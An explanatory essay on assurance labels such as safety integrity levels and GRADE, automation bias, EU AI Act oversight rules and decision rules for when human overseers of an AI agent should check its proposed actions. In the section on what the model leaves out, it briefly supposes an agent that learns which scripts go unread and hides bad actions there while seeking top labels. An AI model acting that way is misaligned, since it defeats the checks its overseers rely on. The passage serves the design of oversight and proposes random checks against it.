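# Graded assurance labels and how human overseers act on them

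## What assurance labels say and how people act on them

An assurance label grades, on a short, fixed scale, how well someone has checked a claim about a system or its output. Engineers attach such labels to the safety functions of industrial plants, and medical panels attach them to the evidence behind a treatment. Each grade is a tier, and the top tier is the strongest claim of assurance. Overseers, the people who can accept, check or reject what a system does or recommends, usually don't have time to check everything, so labels are meant to show them what is worth checking. The worry is that overseers stop checking anything in the top tier, including items that don't belong there.

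### Four verdicts in a queue

Suppose an engineer supervises an AI agent that maintains a company's servers. The agent proposes actions, mostly small scripts, and the engineer has a queue of them to approve before lunch. A tool checks each script for one property, that it never writes to a file outside its own project folder, and shows one of four verdicts next to the script.

*Proven* means that the tool has a mathematical proof that the script has this property for every input, as long as certain assumptions hold, such as that the operating system handles file paths the way its manual describes. *Enforced* means that a mechanism monitors the script while it runs and blocks any write outside the folder. *Unverified* means that no check finished, possibly because the tool ran out of time or nobody wrote a check for that kind of script. *Failed* means that a check finished and found a violation,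 such as a file name that sends the script's output into the customer database.

In this illustrative scale, "unverified" means there is no finding, whereas "failed" is itself a finding, so the labels don't really form a ranking from best to worst, even though they look like one. If nineteen in twenty of the agent's scripts are fine, a script that nobody has checked is probably fine too, and an engineer who treats "unverified" as a mild form of "failed" will throw away a lot of good work.

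The top of the scale has the same problem. A proof covers every possible run, but it gives no protection if one of its assumptions is false. A blocking mechanism acts on the actual run, but it only stops the bad write, and the script may then halt halfway and leave the server in an inconsistent state. "Enforced" is about as good as "proven" for a script that the engineer can run again, but much worse for a payment that must go through exactly once.

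Both verdicts also concern a single property. A "proven" script can still delete everything inside its own folder. A label's scope is the property, assumptions and conditions it covers. An engineer who reads "proven" as "safe" goes beyond that scope, even if the proof is flawless.

### Evidence, harm and advice

Labels are confusing partly because they can grade the strength of the evidence, the probability of harm, or the action the overseer should take. The four verdicts have a different order when ranked by strength of evidence than when ranked by probability of harm, and here the sensible action depends on the probability of harm.

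| Verdict | Strength of evidence | Probability of a violation | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven | Strong, given the assumptions | Very low | Accept |
| Enforced | As good as the testing of the mechanism | Low while the mechanism works | Accept if a blocked run does no damage |
| Unverified | None | Near the agent's average, or worse if difficult scripts defeat the tool | Check, or wait for a check |
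| Failed | Strong, since one real violation settles it | High | Reject or repair |

Ranking the labels by strength of evidence puts "proven" and "failed" together and "unverified" last, whereas "unverified" falls in the middle if they are ranked by probability of harm. Two much older schemes, one from engineering and one from medicine, are clearer about whether they grade the evidence or the probability of harm, although people still confuse the two.

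The engineering scheme is the safety integrity level, or SIL. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, explains how engineers assign a SIL under the international standard IEC 61508. They identify a hazard, estimate the risk and decide how much risk they can tolerate. The difference between the estimated and tolerable risk determines the level, from 1 to 4, of the safety function that has to reduce the risk. In the edition Redmill describes, each level corresponds to a band of failure rates.

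| Level | Probability of failure each time the function has to act (low demand) | Probability of dangerous failure per hour (continuous or high demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

"Low demand" means that the function has to act no more than once a year. The columns differ by a factor of ten thousand because a year has roughly ten thousand hours. At one demand a year, a SIL 4 function should fail no more than once in ten thousand years, while a SIL 1 function could fail as often as once in ten years.

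A SIL sets a target for the probability that one safety function fails dangerously. Nobody has measured that probability. Software doesn't wear out, its faults come from mistakes in specification and design, and no practical amount of testing can confirm rates this low. Engineers therefore use the level to decide how rigorous the development has to be. SIL 1 already requires documented processes, thorough verification and independent assessment, and the higher levels add to that. Redmill passes on a warning from two other engineers, Hamilton and Rees, against concluding that a system has a given SIL because the team followed the process for it. Only records of failures can show whether systems with higher levels fail less often.

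A SIL also loses much of its meaning when people quote it without its scope. Redmill objects to phrases like "a SIL 3 pump", because a pump's safety depends on the system around it. Standards differ in what the number grades. A 1994 guideline for the British motor industry based it on how controllable a vehicle would be after a failure, from 4 for "uncontrollable" down to 0 for "nuisance only". A British defence standard used both the severity of the accident and the probability of failure. Some qualities fall outside the scale. A grade for reliability doesn't measure how quickly a system recovers, for example, and Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed after a momentary loss of power and then needed about an hour to restart.

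The medical scheme, GRADE, keeps two gradings apart on purpose. Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023), in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, report that more than 110 guideline organisations endorse it. A panel first rates the certainty of the evidence about a treatment's effect. Johnston, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, give the definitions:

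- **High:** the panel is very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate.
- **Moderate:** the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different.
- **Low:** the true effect may be substantially different.
- **Very low:** the true effect is probably substantially different.

Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low, and the panel then takes account of problems such as bias and imprecision.

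This grade rates only the evidence, so a panel can have high certainty that a drug is useless. Each grade also applies to only one outcome, so a drug has no single grade. Lima and colleagues give the example of baricitinib for severe COVID-19, where the World Health Organization's panel had high certainty about deaths (110 per 1,000 patients with the drug, 130 without) but only moderate certainty about the need for mechanical ventilation.

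GRADE also grades recommendations as strong or weak, and this grading is advice. A strong recommendation means that almost all well-informed patients would choose the same option. A weak one means that most would but a fair number would not, so the doctor needs to find out what the particular patient cares about. Johnston and colleagues note that doctors should expect to spend more time on a decision when the recommendation is weak. Lima and colleagues concede that doctors arguably ought to discuss the decision even when the recommendation is strong, but say there is rarely time. A strong recommendation is therefore supposed to save effort. Less checking in the top tier is not enough to show that something has gone wrong, because the label may be working as intended.

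The strength of advice and the certainty of its evidence usually rise and fall together. Lima and colleagues generally treat strong advice on low-certainty evidence as a warning sign. The exceptions are mainly emergencies. For example, doctors should give vitamin K to a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding into the brain, even if the evidence is weak, because waiting could be fatal. A single merged grade would hide either the urgency of the advice or the weakness of the evidence.

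Any short scale also divides a continuum of certainty into a few tiers, so two nearly identical items can land in different tiers and get very different treatment. Johnston and colleagues admit that using four tiers is somewhat arbitrary, but they think the simplicity is worth it. That seems right for a busy reader.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

The discussion so far has covered what labels mean, but not whether they are accurate or how people use them. The tier error rate is the share of items in a tier that are wrong or unsafe. A label is calibrated if the items in each tier turn out right as often as the label leads readers to expect. The outcome also depends on how people use the label. They can still make bad decisions with a well-calibrated label, and a poorly calibrated one does little damage if everybody ignores it.

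Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a label without checking further. The alternative is a cross-check, which means looking at the underlying evidence before acting. People's trust in a system often doesn't match their reliance on it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe an experiment in which radiologists rated advice from an AI as lower in quality but relied on it anyway. The engineer with the queue might approve every "proven" script without much faith in the tool, just because time is short. A questionnaire about trust is therefore poor evidence of how people behave, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) also argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 experiments.

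Over-trust is also a behaviour. It means relying on a label more than its tier's error rate and the stakes justify. Suppose one "proven" script in a thousand is bad and the engineer approves 200 a week without reading them, so a bad one gets through about every five weeks. This habit is over-trust if a bad script would destroy the customer database, but not if the engineer would only have to spend ten minutes restoring a folder, since reading all 200 would then be a waste of time.

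About ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis review use a cruder measure, which always counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. By that measure the engineer over-relies every five weeks, however sensible the policy. Raees and Papangelis also discuss the problem that, when someone accepts correct advice, the score can't show whether they judged the advice well or had already reached the same answer. To get around this, 20 of the 22 experiments had participants decide before seeing the AI's advice. That is reasonable in the laboratory, but in the queue the verdict is in view from the start. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or crowd workers, so their results may not carry over to professional overseers.

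The opposite failure is under-use, which means checking or rejecting more than the error rate and the stakes justify. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that the psychologists Parasuraman and Riley called the two failures "misuse" and "disuse" in 1997. Under-use gets less attention, presumably because it wastes time rather than causing accidents, but an engineer who re-reads every "proven" script gains nothing from the proofs.

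Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated verdict instead of looking for evidence oneself. The standard account is a review of the experiments by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They describe two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong verdict, as when the engineer approves a "proven" script that visibly does the wrong thing. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because no warning appeared. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and in teams as well as individuals, and they concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They also linked it to complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, so if they are right, the engineer will cross-check least on the busiest days.

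Macnamara (2026) points out that the systems in those early studies followed fixed rules, so the same input always gave the same output, and suggests that people may be especially susceptible to bias from AI. A proof checker or a blocking mechanism also follows fixed rules, so the older findings may apply better to assurance labels than to the agent the labels describe. This is a guess, and it fails if another AI assigns the verdicts.

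Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. Many of the studies found that people followed wrong advice from AI, but three did not. In one of these three, on employment decisions, participants followed the advice selectively, when it matched their existing stereotypes. Trust explains only part of people's reliance on AI. In one study, it accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance. People are also more likely to trust a system too much when its output takes a lot of effort to verify. The label "proven" may therefore invite undue trust, since few overseers can read a formal proof.

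The 2010 conclusion about training now looks a little too pessimistic. Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias, and in one study of wound care, clinicians with specific training were less likely to agree with false AI recommendations. Experts can still show the bias, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It seems best to treat the bias as real without assuming its size in advance.

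### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too heavily. Providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of this tendency, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law treats it as disproportionate.

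None of this is binding yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which follows the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to the wording, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", delayed the start of the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

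Awareness of automation bias may achieve little on its own. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Experimental evidence is limited, but in a study of hiring decisions that Romeo and Conti review, people verified an AI's recommendations more thoroughly after learning that it could make mistakes. Reminders of their own responsibility made no significant difference.

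## When graded labels should improve decisions

An ideal decision-maker would never make worse decisions after seeing an assurance label, even a rather inaccurate one. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this result in the early 1950s. Labels can do harm because real overseers depart from this ideal, for example through automation bias.

### Blackwell's result

Suppose the tool in the engineer's queue has two settings. One shows all four verdicts, and the other merges "proven" and "enforced" into a single verdict, "passed". An engineer who sees all four verdicts can always treat the top two as the same, so the finer setting can't force a worse decision. Sometimes it allows a better one, as with the payment that must go through exactly once. For the same reason, a fault that scrambled some of the verdicts at random couldn't allow better decisions, because an engineer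 with clean verdicts could scramble them too.

Blackwell also showed the converse, that if one signal is at least as useful as another for every possible decision, then the second is equivalent to a merged or scrambled version of the first. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines "more informative" by this test of usefulness for every decision. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. A tool that looks for writes outside the project folder is neither more nor less informative than one that looks for leaked passwords, since the better choice depends on which problem the engineer is worried about.

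The ideal decision-maker in this theorem knows how often each verdict is wrong, updates beliefs by the rules of probability, and picks the action with the best expected result. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) examines people who update incorrectly and finds that overreacting to information is much more dangerous than underreacting.

In one of Whitmeyer's examples, a person can take a gamble that wins 20 or loses 30, so it is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 60%. The person initially estimates that chance at 50% and would decline. A favourable signal then justifies raising the estimate to about 56%, which is still too low. Someone who overreacts and raises it to 62.5% will take the gamble, lose nearly 2 on average, and end up worse off than without the signal. An engineer who reads "proven" as "safe" makes the same kind of mistake.

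People who underreact to a signal can miss opportunities, but they are never worse off than they would be with no signal. Adding a tier to the signal can still hurt them too. Whitmeyer uses the same gamble to describe a person who moves only halfway from the starting belief to the correct one. This person earns 5 on average from a signal with two grades but only about 4.6 from a more informative signal with three, because the middle grade is just enough to justify the gamble, but the person underreacts to it and declines.

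### The checking rule

For an overseer deciding whether to check an item or simply accept it, the rule is to check when

error rate × loss × chance of catching the error > cost of checking.

Suppose a bad action costs $1,000, and a check costs $5 and catches 90% of errors. Checking then saves money on average when the error rate is above 5 ÷ (1,000 × 0.9), or about 0.56%.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a version of this rule for AI agents that pass work to one another. Their rule also includes the chance that the next agent doesn't introduce a new error, because checking an input is less useful when the next step may ruin the work anyway. They also consider a cheap automated check that can deteriorate without anyone noticing. Under their simplest assumptions, the overseer should use this check, if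 it is worth using at all, until the suspected chance of deterioration passes a threshold. After that, the overseer should do whatever would be best if the check had certainly deteriorated, which can mean not checking at all. In the engineer's case, if the chance of catching an error fell from 90% to 30%, the chance of error needed to justify a check would rise from 0.56% to 1.7%, so it would make sense to check less even though more errors would get through.

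If all the items in a batch have the same error rate, loss and checking cost, the best policy is to check either all of them or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes a similar rule for parts arriving at a factory, taken from *Out of the Crisis* by the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming, which holds under certain conditions. Labels split a queue that would otherwise be one batch into four, so the engineer can check one tier completely and skip another. The rule assumes that the process behind each batch is stable, so that past error rates still apply.

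The engineer can also reject an action without checking it. Medicine has a well-known model with the same three options. *The threshold model revisited* explains that Pauker and Kassirer's original version had one threshold, a probability of disease above which the doctor should treat. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes their extension to cases where an imperfect test is available. The doctor does nothing when the probability is low, tests when it is intermediate and treats without testing when it is high. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same structure for AI output that comes with an easily obtained confidence score and can also go to a more resource-intensive check, such as human inspection.

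Suppose rejecting a sound action costs the engineer 50, and checks never flag a sound action as wrong. The second threshold is then an error rate of 30%, where rejecting and checking both cost 35 on average. Rejecting has a 70% chance of wasting 50, while checking costs 5 plus a 3% chance of missing an error that costs 1,000. The engineer should therefore accept below 0.56%, check between 0.56% and 30%, and reject above 30%.

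A calibrated label can still be useless. Kiyani and colleagues point out that a score that gives every item the average probability of being correct is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish one item from another. A useful score must also be "sharp", meaning often close to 0 or 1. For a scale with a few tiers, the tiers' error rates must differ enough that the engineer should treat some tiers differently from others.

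### A thousand actions

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Real checking rates have to come from experiments, and real tier error rates from records of failures.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 33 are wrong. An overseer without labels misses 40% of the errors, so 13.2 get through on average. With labels, the same overseer barely looks at the proven actions and concentrates on the bottom two tiers.

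| Verdict | Actions | Error rate | Errors | Share of errors missed with labels | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven | 600 | 0.5% | 3 | 95% | 2.85 |
| Enforced | 250 | 2% | 5 | 70% | 3.5 |
| Unverified | 130 | 10% | 13 | 10% | 1.3 |
| Failed | 20 | 60% | 12 | 5% | 0.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.3% | 33 | 25% | 8.25 |

The labels prevent about five errors, even though the overseer uses them badly. Enforced actions are wrong 2% of the time, well above the 0.56% threshold, so the overseer should check all of them. Instead, the overseer lets through more errors from this tier than from any other.

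Suppose the proven tier is less reliable than anyone thinks, perhaps because an operating system update has broken one of the assumptions behind the proofs. The verdicts on the screen look the same, so the overseer acts on them as before.

| True error rate of the proven tier | Total errors | Get through without labels | Get through with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33 | 13.2 | 8.25 |
| 1% | 36 | 14.4 | 11.1 |
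| 2% | 42 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 5% | 60 | 24 | 33.9 |

When 2% of actions in the proven tier are wrong, the labels no longer reduce the number of errors the overseer lets through, and above 2% they increase it. At 2%, the proven tier's error rate is still less than half that of the whole queue, where 4.2% of actions are wrong. The label still indicates which actions are safer, but the overseer relaxes more than the difference in error rates justifies.

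Labels reduce the number of errors that get through only if they reduce the miss rate averaged over the errors. In the first table, this average falls from 40% to 25%. The average over all actions is 76%, but that figure is misleading because most actions are in the proven tier, where the overseer hardly looks. Labels can help even when the engineer approves most of the queue unread, as long as few of the errors are in the unread part. With these miss rates, labels stop helping once the proven tier contains more than about 29% of all the errors.

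Labels also save time. If each check catches 90% of errors, an overseer who misses 40% of them must be checking about two-thirds of the queue, or 667 actions. The overseer with labels needs only about 247 checks, assuming they reject nearly all the failed actions without checking them. After subtracting the loss from sound actions rejected this way, the saving is worth about 1,700, or slightly less than two missed errors. Including this saving raises the break-even point for the proven tier from 2% to about 2.5%.

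An ideal overseer who knew the true error rates would still gain from the labels if the proven tier's error rate were 2%, as Blackwell's result would suggest. The total loss from checks, missed errors and wrongly rejected actions would be 9,200 without labels and 8,300 with them. If the proven tier's error rate were 0.5%, the totals would be 8,300 and 7,100. Skipping checks on the proven tier accounts for only 300 of that 1,200 difference, because 0.5% is so close to the threshold for checking. The other 900 comes from rejecting the failed actions without reading them.

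The top tier helps much more when time is short. Suppose the overseer can make only 400 checks. Without labels, random checks catch about 12 of the 33 errors. With labels, the overseer can reject the 20 failed actions, check all the enforced and unverified ones, and stop about 28 errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) gives the general principle that a fixed number of checks, each using the same resources, should go where each one removes the most expected error.

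### When skipping the top tier is over-trust

Whether an engineer who never checks proven actions is over-trusting them depends on the error rate. At 0.5%, a check costs 5 and saves 4.5 on average, so the engineer is right to skip it. At 2%, a check still costs 5 but saves 18 on average, so skipping it is over-trust. The engineer behaves the same way in both cases, so an observer could not tell from the behaviour alone which case applies.

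Wrongly skipping the checks does much more harm than wrongly keeping them. Over 600 proven actions, skipping gains 300 if the error rate is 0.5% but loses 7,800 if it is 2%. If those are the only two possible rates, the engineer should skip the tier only when more than 96% sure that the true rate is 0.5%, which is a lot of confidence to have in a tier that nobody checks.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define over-reliance by comparing how often a person follows an AI's recommendation with how often a rational decision-maker would in the same situation, counting only cases where the person would otherwise have chosen differently. They measure the difference in lost payoff, so a mistake close to the threshold counts for little. In this example, an engineer who checked every proven action at 0.5% would lose only 300 over the whole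 tier, which is hardly worth correcting.

Guo and colleagues also distinguish the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss from being unable to tell which recommendations deserve reliance. The engineer's queue has a rough parallel. An engineer who checks 380 actions at random accepts as many unread as one who checks 380 from the enforced and unverified tiers, but catches about 11 errors instead of 16. Telling the first engineer to trust the agent less wouldn't help them choose which actions to check.

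Studies of complacency also need a standard of optimal behaviour. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often operators in a flight simulation should look at an automated task. The best strategy in that simulation was the same at every level of reliability, whereas the checking rule depends heavily on the error rate. Whether an operator counts as complacent depends partly on which model of good monitoring the researcher chooses.

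### Random checks of the top tier

An engineer who never opens scripts labeled "proven" finds no errors in that tier, whether the true error rate is 0.5% or 2%. Some bad actions will become obvious later, for example by crashing a server, but subtler ones, such as sending a slightly wrong invoice, may never be noticed.

Learning theorists call this problem "apple tasting", because a taster finds out about an apple only by biting into it. In this setting, which Helmbold and colleagues introduced in 2000, a learner chooses between two predictions and sees the truth only after making one particular prediction. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this makes some problems harder. A learner who always saw the truth would make a limited number of mistakes on these problems, however long the sequence. With one-sided feedback, the expected number keeps growing, roughly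 with the square root of the sequence's length.

The usual remedy is to check some cases that one would otherwise have skipped. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies this to a program that predicts when an easily obtained source of advice will disagree with an expert. The program consults the expert whenever it predicts disagreement. It also does so in a random selection of the cases where it predicts agreement, because otherwise it would never discover when those predictions were wrong.

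Kiyani and colleagues build the same remedy into their method for deciding when to use a more demanding check. Their algorithm accepts high-scoring answers but sends a small random share of them for checking. When too many turn out wrong, it raises the score an answer needs for acceptance. It weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an error found in a 5% sample counts as twenty. They prove that the share of wrong answers it accepts stays close to a chosen target, without assuming that the initial score is reliable or that the questions stay similar. Even with the random checks, the method saves effort. On Sudoku puzzles, it solved 43.1% with 2.87 demanding checks per puzzle, while checking every step solved 44.2% with 5.32.

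The engineer could distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from one of 2% with about 500 random checks of proven actions. Since each check catches 90% of errors, they should find about two errors at the lower rate and nine at the higher. If the engineer takes five or more as evidence of the higher rate, the chance of a wrong conclusion is about 8% when the true rate is 0.5% and 5% when it is 2%. At 30 random checks per 1,000 actions, this would take about 17,000 actions, which may be too slow if the tier's error rate can rise overnight.

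These checks have a low net cost in this example because they also catch errors. At a 0.5% error rate, each check costs 5 and saves 4.5 on average, so 500 checks have a net cost of 250. They would be harder to justify for a tier with an error rate of one in a million, where almost every check would find nothing and 500 clean results would be very weak evidence that the rate is that low.

The selection has to be random. An engineer who opens only the proven scripts that look odd will probably find a higher error rate than the tier has, while opening only the short ones may give a lower rate.

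The top tier can even be the best place to check. Krishnamaneni models nine AI agents that vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is wrong 20% of the time, except in one case in ten, when they all rely on the same bad evidence. If bad evidence makes each agent wrong 80% of the time, 10% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, and the best policy is to check close votes. If it makes each agent wrong 90% of the time, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, because the agents are then more likely to be unanimous when they share bad evidence than when they don't. In this second case, with the same number of checks, 9.98% of final verdicts are wrong if the checks concentrate on close votes, 9.41% if they are random, and 6.73% if they go where the expected gain is largest, starting with the unanimous votes. An overseer who treated unanimity as the top tier and skipped it would never learn how often unanimous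 verdicts are wrong. Krishnamaneni recommends sampling cases at every level of agreement to estimate how often both the majority and the checker are wrong.

### What the model leaves out

The example assumes that checks are equally good whatever the label says. But an engineer who expects to find nothing may read less carefully, and may also make the same mistakes as the tool, for instance by relying on the same incorrect manual about file paths. Random checks would then make the tier look better than it is. In one version of Krishnamaneni's model, where the checker is always wrong when the agents share bad evidence, checking every case leaves 11.8% of verdicts wrong, slightly more than the 11.57% with no checking.

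Real overseers also reject some sound actions after checking them. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion includes false alarms and misses, how bad each one is, and how common failures are. Leaving out false alarms makes checking look better than it is. So does ignoring the work of repair, because catching a bad action prevents the loss but somebody still has to redo the work.

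The example also assumes that whoever does the check bears the full loss from an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the interests of workers and their institution separately. If the engineer bears only a tenth of the company's loss of 1,000, the engineer's threshold for checking rises from 0.56% to 5.6%. Skipping checks on a proven tier with a 2% error rate is then rational for the engineer but over-trust from the company's point of view. More information about the tier won't fix that. The company would have to make checks take less effort or change what the engineer is accountable for.

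The example also gives every action the same loss. A proven action with a potential loss of 100,000 is worth checking even at an error rate of 0.5%.

Finally, the error rates in the example stay the same whatever the overseer does. Anand and Singh exclude this kind of feedback from their model, along with adversarial signals and errors that agents share because they run on the same underlying AI. An agent that learned which scripts nobody reads could put its bad actions in them, and would then have a reason to seek the top label for the scripts that most need checking. Random checks would help against this too, as long as the agent couldn't predict which scripts the engineer would open.

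## Do higher tiers fail less often? Records from engineering and medicine

The checking rule needs an error rate for each tier. Failure records for safety integrity levels are sparse and don't compare one level with another. Researchers have compared GRADE's tiers directly, and their results suggest that the top tier may be more dependable than the rest, but that the three lower tiers are hard to tell apart.

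High tiers are difficult to test because they allow so few failures. The ceiling for SIL 4 in continuous operation is one dangerous failure in 10⁸ hours. To be 95% confident that a function meets it, an engineer would need about 3 × 10⁸ hours of operation with no dangerous failures. That is about 34,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for a thousand units. For the SIL 1 ceiling, one unit would need about 34 years.

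### Two meanings of a SIL

*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) traces the trouble with SILs to the history of the term. Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced the idea in its guidelines for programmable electronic systems, when engineers thought they couldn't treat software failures as probabilities. The level was a substitute for a failure rate. It described how well a safety function had to avoid failures from design faults, and labelled a suitable set of software development methods. IEC 61508 then added target rates for dangerous failures, so a SIL is now both a failure target and a set of methods.

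Bishop sees "no technical basis" for the link between the methods and the failure rate. The standard recommends techniques such as module testing, static analysis and formal proof, which implies that software developed with the right techniques will meet the target failure rate. At best this could hold on average, and a particular project might use every recommended technique and still miss the target. Like Hamilton and Rees, Bishop objects when engineers claim the failure rate based on the methods alone.

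The European railway standards show how loose the link between assurance level and failure rate is. They give each of the four safety integrity levels (SILs) its own band of failure rates, but the software standard prescribes the same methods for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, and the same for SIL 1 as for SIL 2, as Short (2019) points out in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* Two programs can therefore be developed by identical processes even though their target failure rates differ by a factor of ten.

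The label also doesn't reflect a system's architecture. If two independently designed subsystems can each shut down a plant, both have to fail before anyone is in danger, but the software in each still has to satisfy all the requirements of the overall SIL.

### From faults to failure rates

Bishop suggests connecting the two meanings through the number of faults in the software. He uses a result that he and a colleague, Bloomfield, published in 1996. Suppose a program contains N faults and runs for T hours under the conditions of real use, and the programmers fix each fault once it has caused d failures. After that time, the program's failure rate λ can be no higher than

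λ ≤ Nd / (eT)

where e is about 2.718.

The reasoning is simplest when d is 1, meaning the programmers fix a fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at a rate of φ per hour survives T hours of testing with probability e^(−φT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is φ × e^(−φT). This is small for a fault that rarely triggers, and also for one that triggers often, because testing has almost certainly exposed it. The worst case is a fault with φ = 1/T, which contributes 1/(eT), so N faults together contribute at most N/(eT).

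To meet a SIL, this bound has to be no higher than the level's maximum rate of dangerous failures. With d = 1, the number of dangerous faults in the software must therefore satisfy

N ≤ e × (maximum rate) × T

Bishop assumes that the final system gets no more than 10,000 hours of testing, which is a little over a year.

| Level | Maximum dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous faults allowed | Required chance of no dangerous fault |
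|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 | 73% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 97.3% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 99.73% |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

A program can't contain a quarter of a fault, so Bishop interprets the fractions as probabilities. Even SIL 1 software needs a 73% chance of having no dangerous faults. Each higher level divides the permitted number of dangerous faults by ten, so for the same program, SIL 4 methods would have to eliminate 999 of every 1,000 that just-adequate SIL 1 methods leave behind. Bishop thinks this partly justifies the extra rigour the standard demands at higher levels, but says it isn't easy to determine how many faults the extra methods remove.

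The number of faults also tends to grow in proportion to a program's length. Good commercial practice can achieve about three faults per 1,000 lines, so the same process might leave three faults in a program of 1,000 lines and 3,000 in a program of a million. The same list of methods therefore can't deliver the same failure rate for both programs.

### A SIL 1 project with 200,000 lines of code

Bishop applies the bound to an anonymised project whose developers followed a process that complied with SIL 1. He describes its data as fairly typical of SIL 1 work. In the system's 200,000 lines of new code, the developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. From the trend in fault discoveries, he estimates that 20 to 40 faults remained at the start of final testing, including one or two dangerous ones.

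Final testing lasted 1,060 hours. If one dangerous fault remained, the bound gives an average of e × 1,060, or about 2,880 hours, between dangerous failures. If two remained, it gives 1,440 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours, about 35 to 70 times the predicted figures.

This prediction is a worst case, and the system did better. The bound also implied a failure of some kind every 72 to 144 hours, but only seven faults were found in the next 3,000 hours of operation, about one every 430 hours, and none was dangerous. Still, the software could easily beat the bound and miss the target. Bishop cites empirical arguments that the real rate is at most ten times better than the bound, which would mean no more than 28,800 hours between dangerous failures. He also calculates a figure by assuming that 3% of failures are dangerous, since 3% of the faults were. This gives only 14,000 hours,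 and he admits that he can't justify the assumption.

The evidence from operation is weak, because 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure can't distinguish a system that fails every 14,000 hours from one that fails every 100,000. Still, the SIL 1 label accurately described the team's methods, but anyone who read it as a failure rate would probably have been badly wrong. The system was safe enough for its purpose only because external safeguards limited the harm from dangerous failures.

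A shorter program would have been more likely to meet the SIL 1 limit. Bishop calculates that a 10,000-line program developed by the same process would contain about 0.05 dangerous faults after release, well below the limit of 0.27. But that limit assumes 10,000 hours of testing. With the real project's 1,060 hours, the limit would be about 0.03, and even the shorter program would exceed it.

Bishop would give the two meanings separate names and define the software meaning by the number of dangerous faults left in the program. He also proposes starting the lowest band at one failure per 1,000 hours, because some legitimate safety systems have reliability targets below SIL 1.

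### Counting failures in SIL 4 railway signalling

A retired engineer named Short tried to measure the failure rate of SIL 4 equipment directly. Railways use a lot of it, including interlockings, which prevent signals from sending two trains onto conflicting routes, and the onboard units that supervise trains under ERTMS, the European train control standard.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the total hours of operation. Short had to estimate the hours from public sources, mostly manufacturers' data sheets. He generally assumed that installations of each type of interlocking had continued at a steady rate until the date of his source and then stopped.

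| Equipment | Basis for the estimate | Equipment-hours |
|---|---|---|
| ERTMS onboard units | 12,950 vehicles by 2018, with a third of the full hours counted | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| SSI interlockings | About 750 by 2007 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Westrace interlockings | More than 1,200 applications by 2014 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | 20,000 signals by 2014, at an assumed 50 per interlocking | 0.6 × 10⁸ |
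| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016 | 0.5 × 10⁸ |
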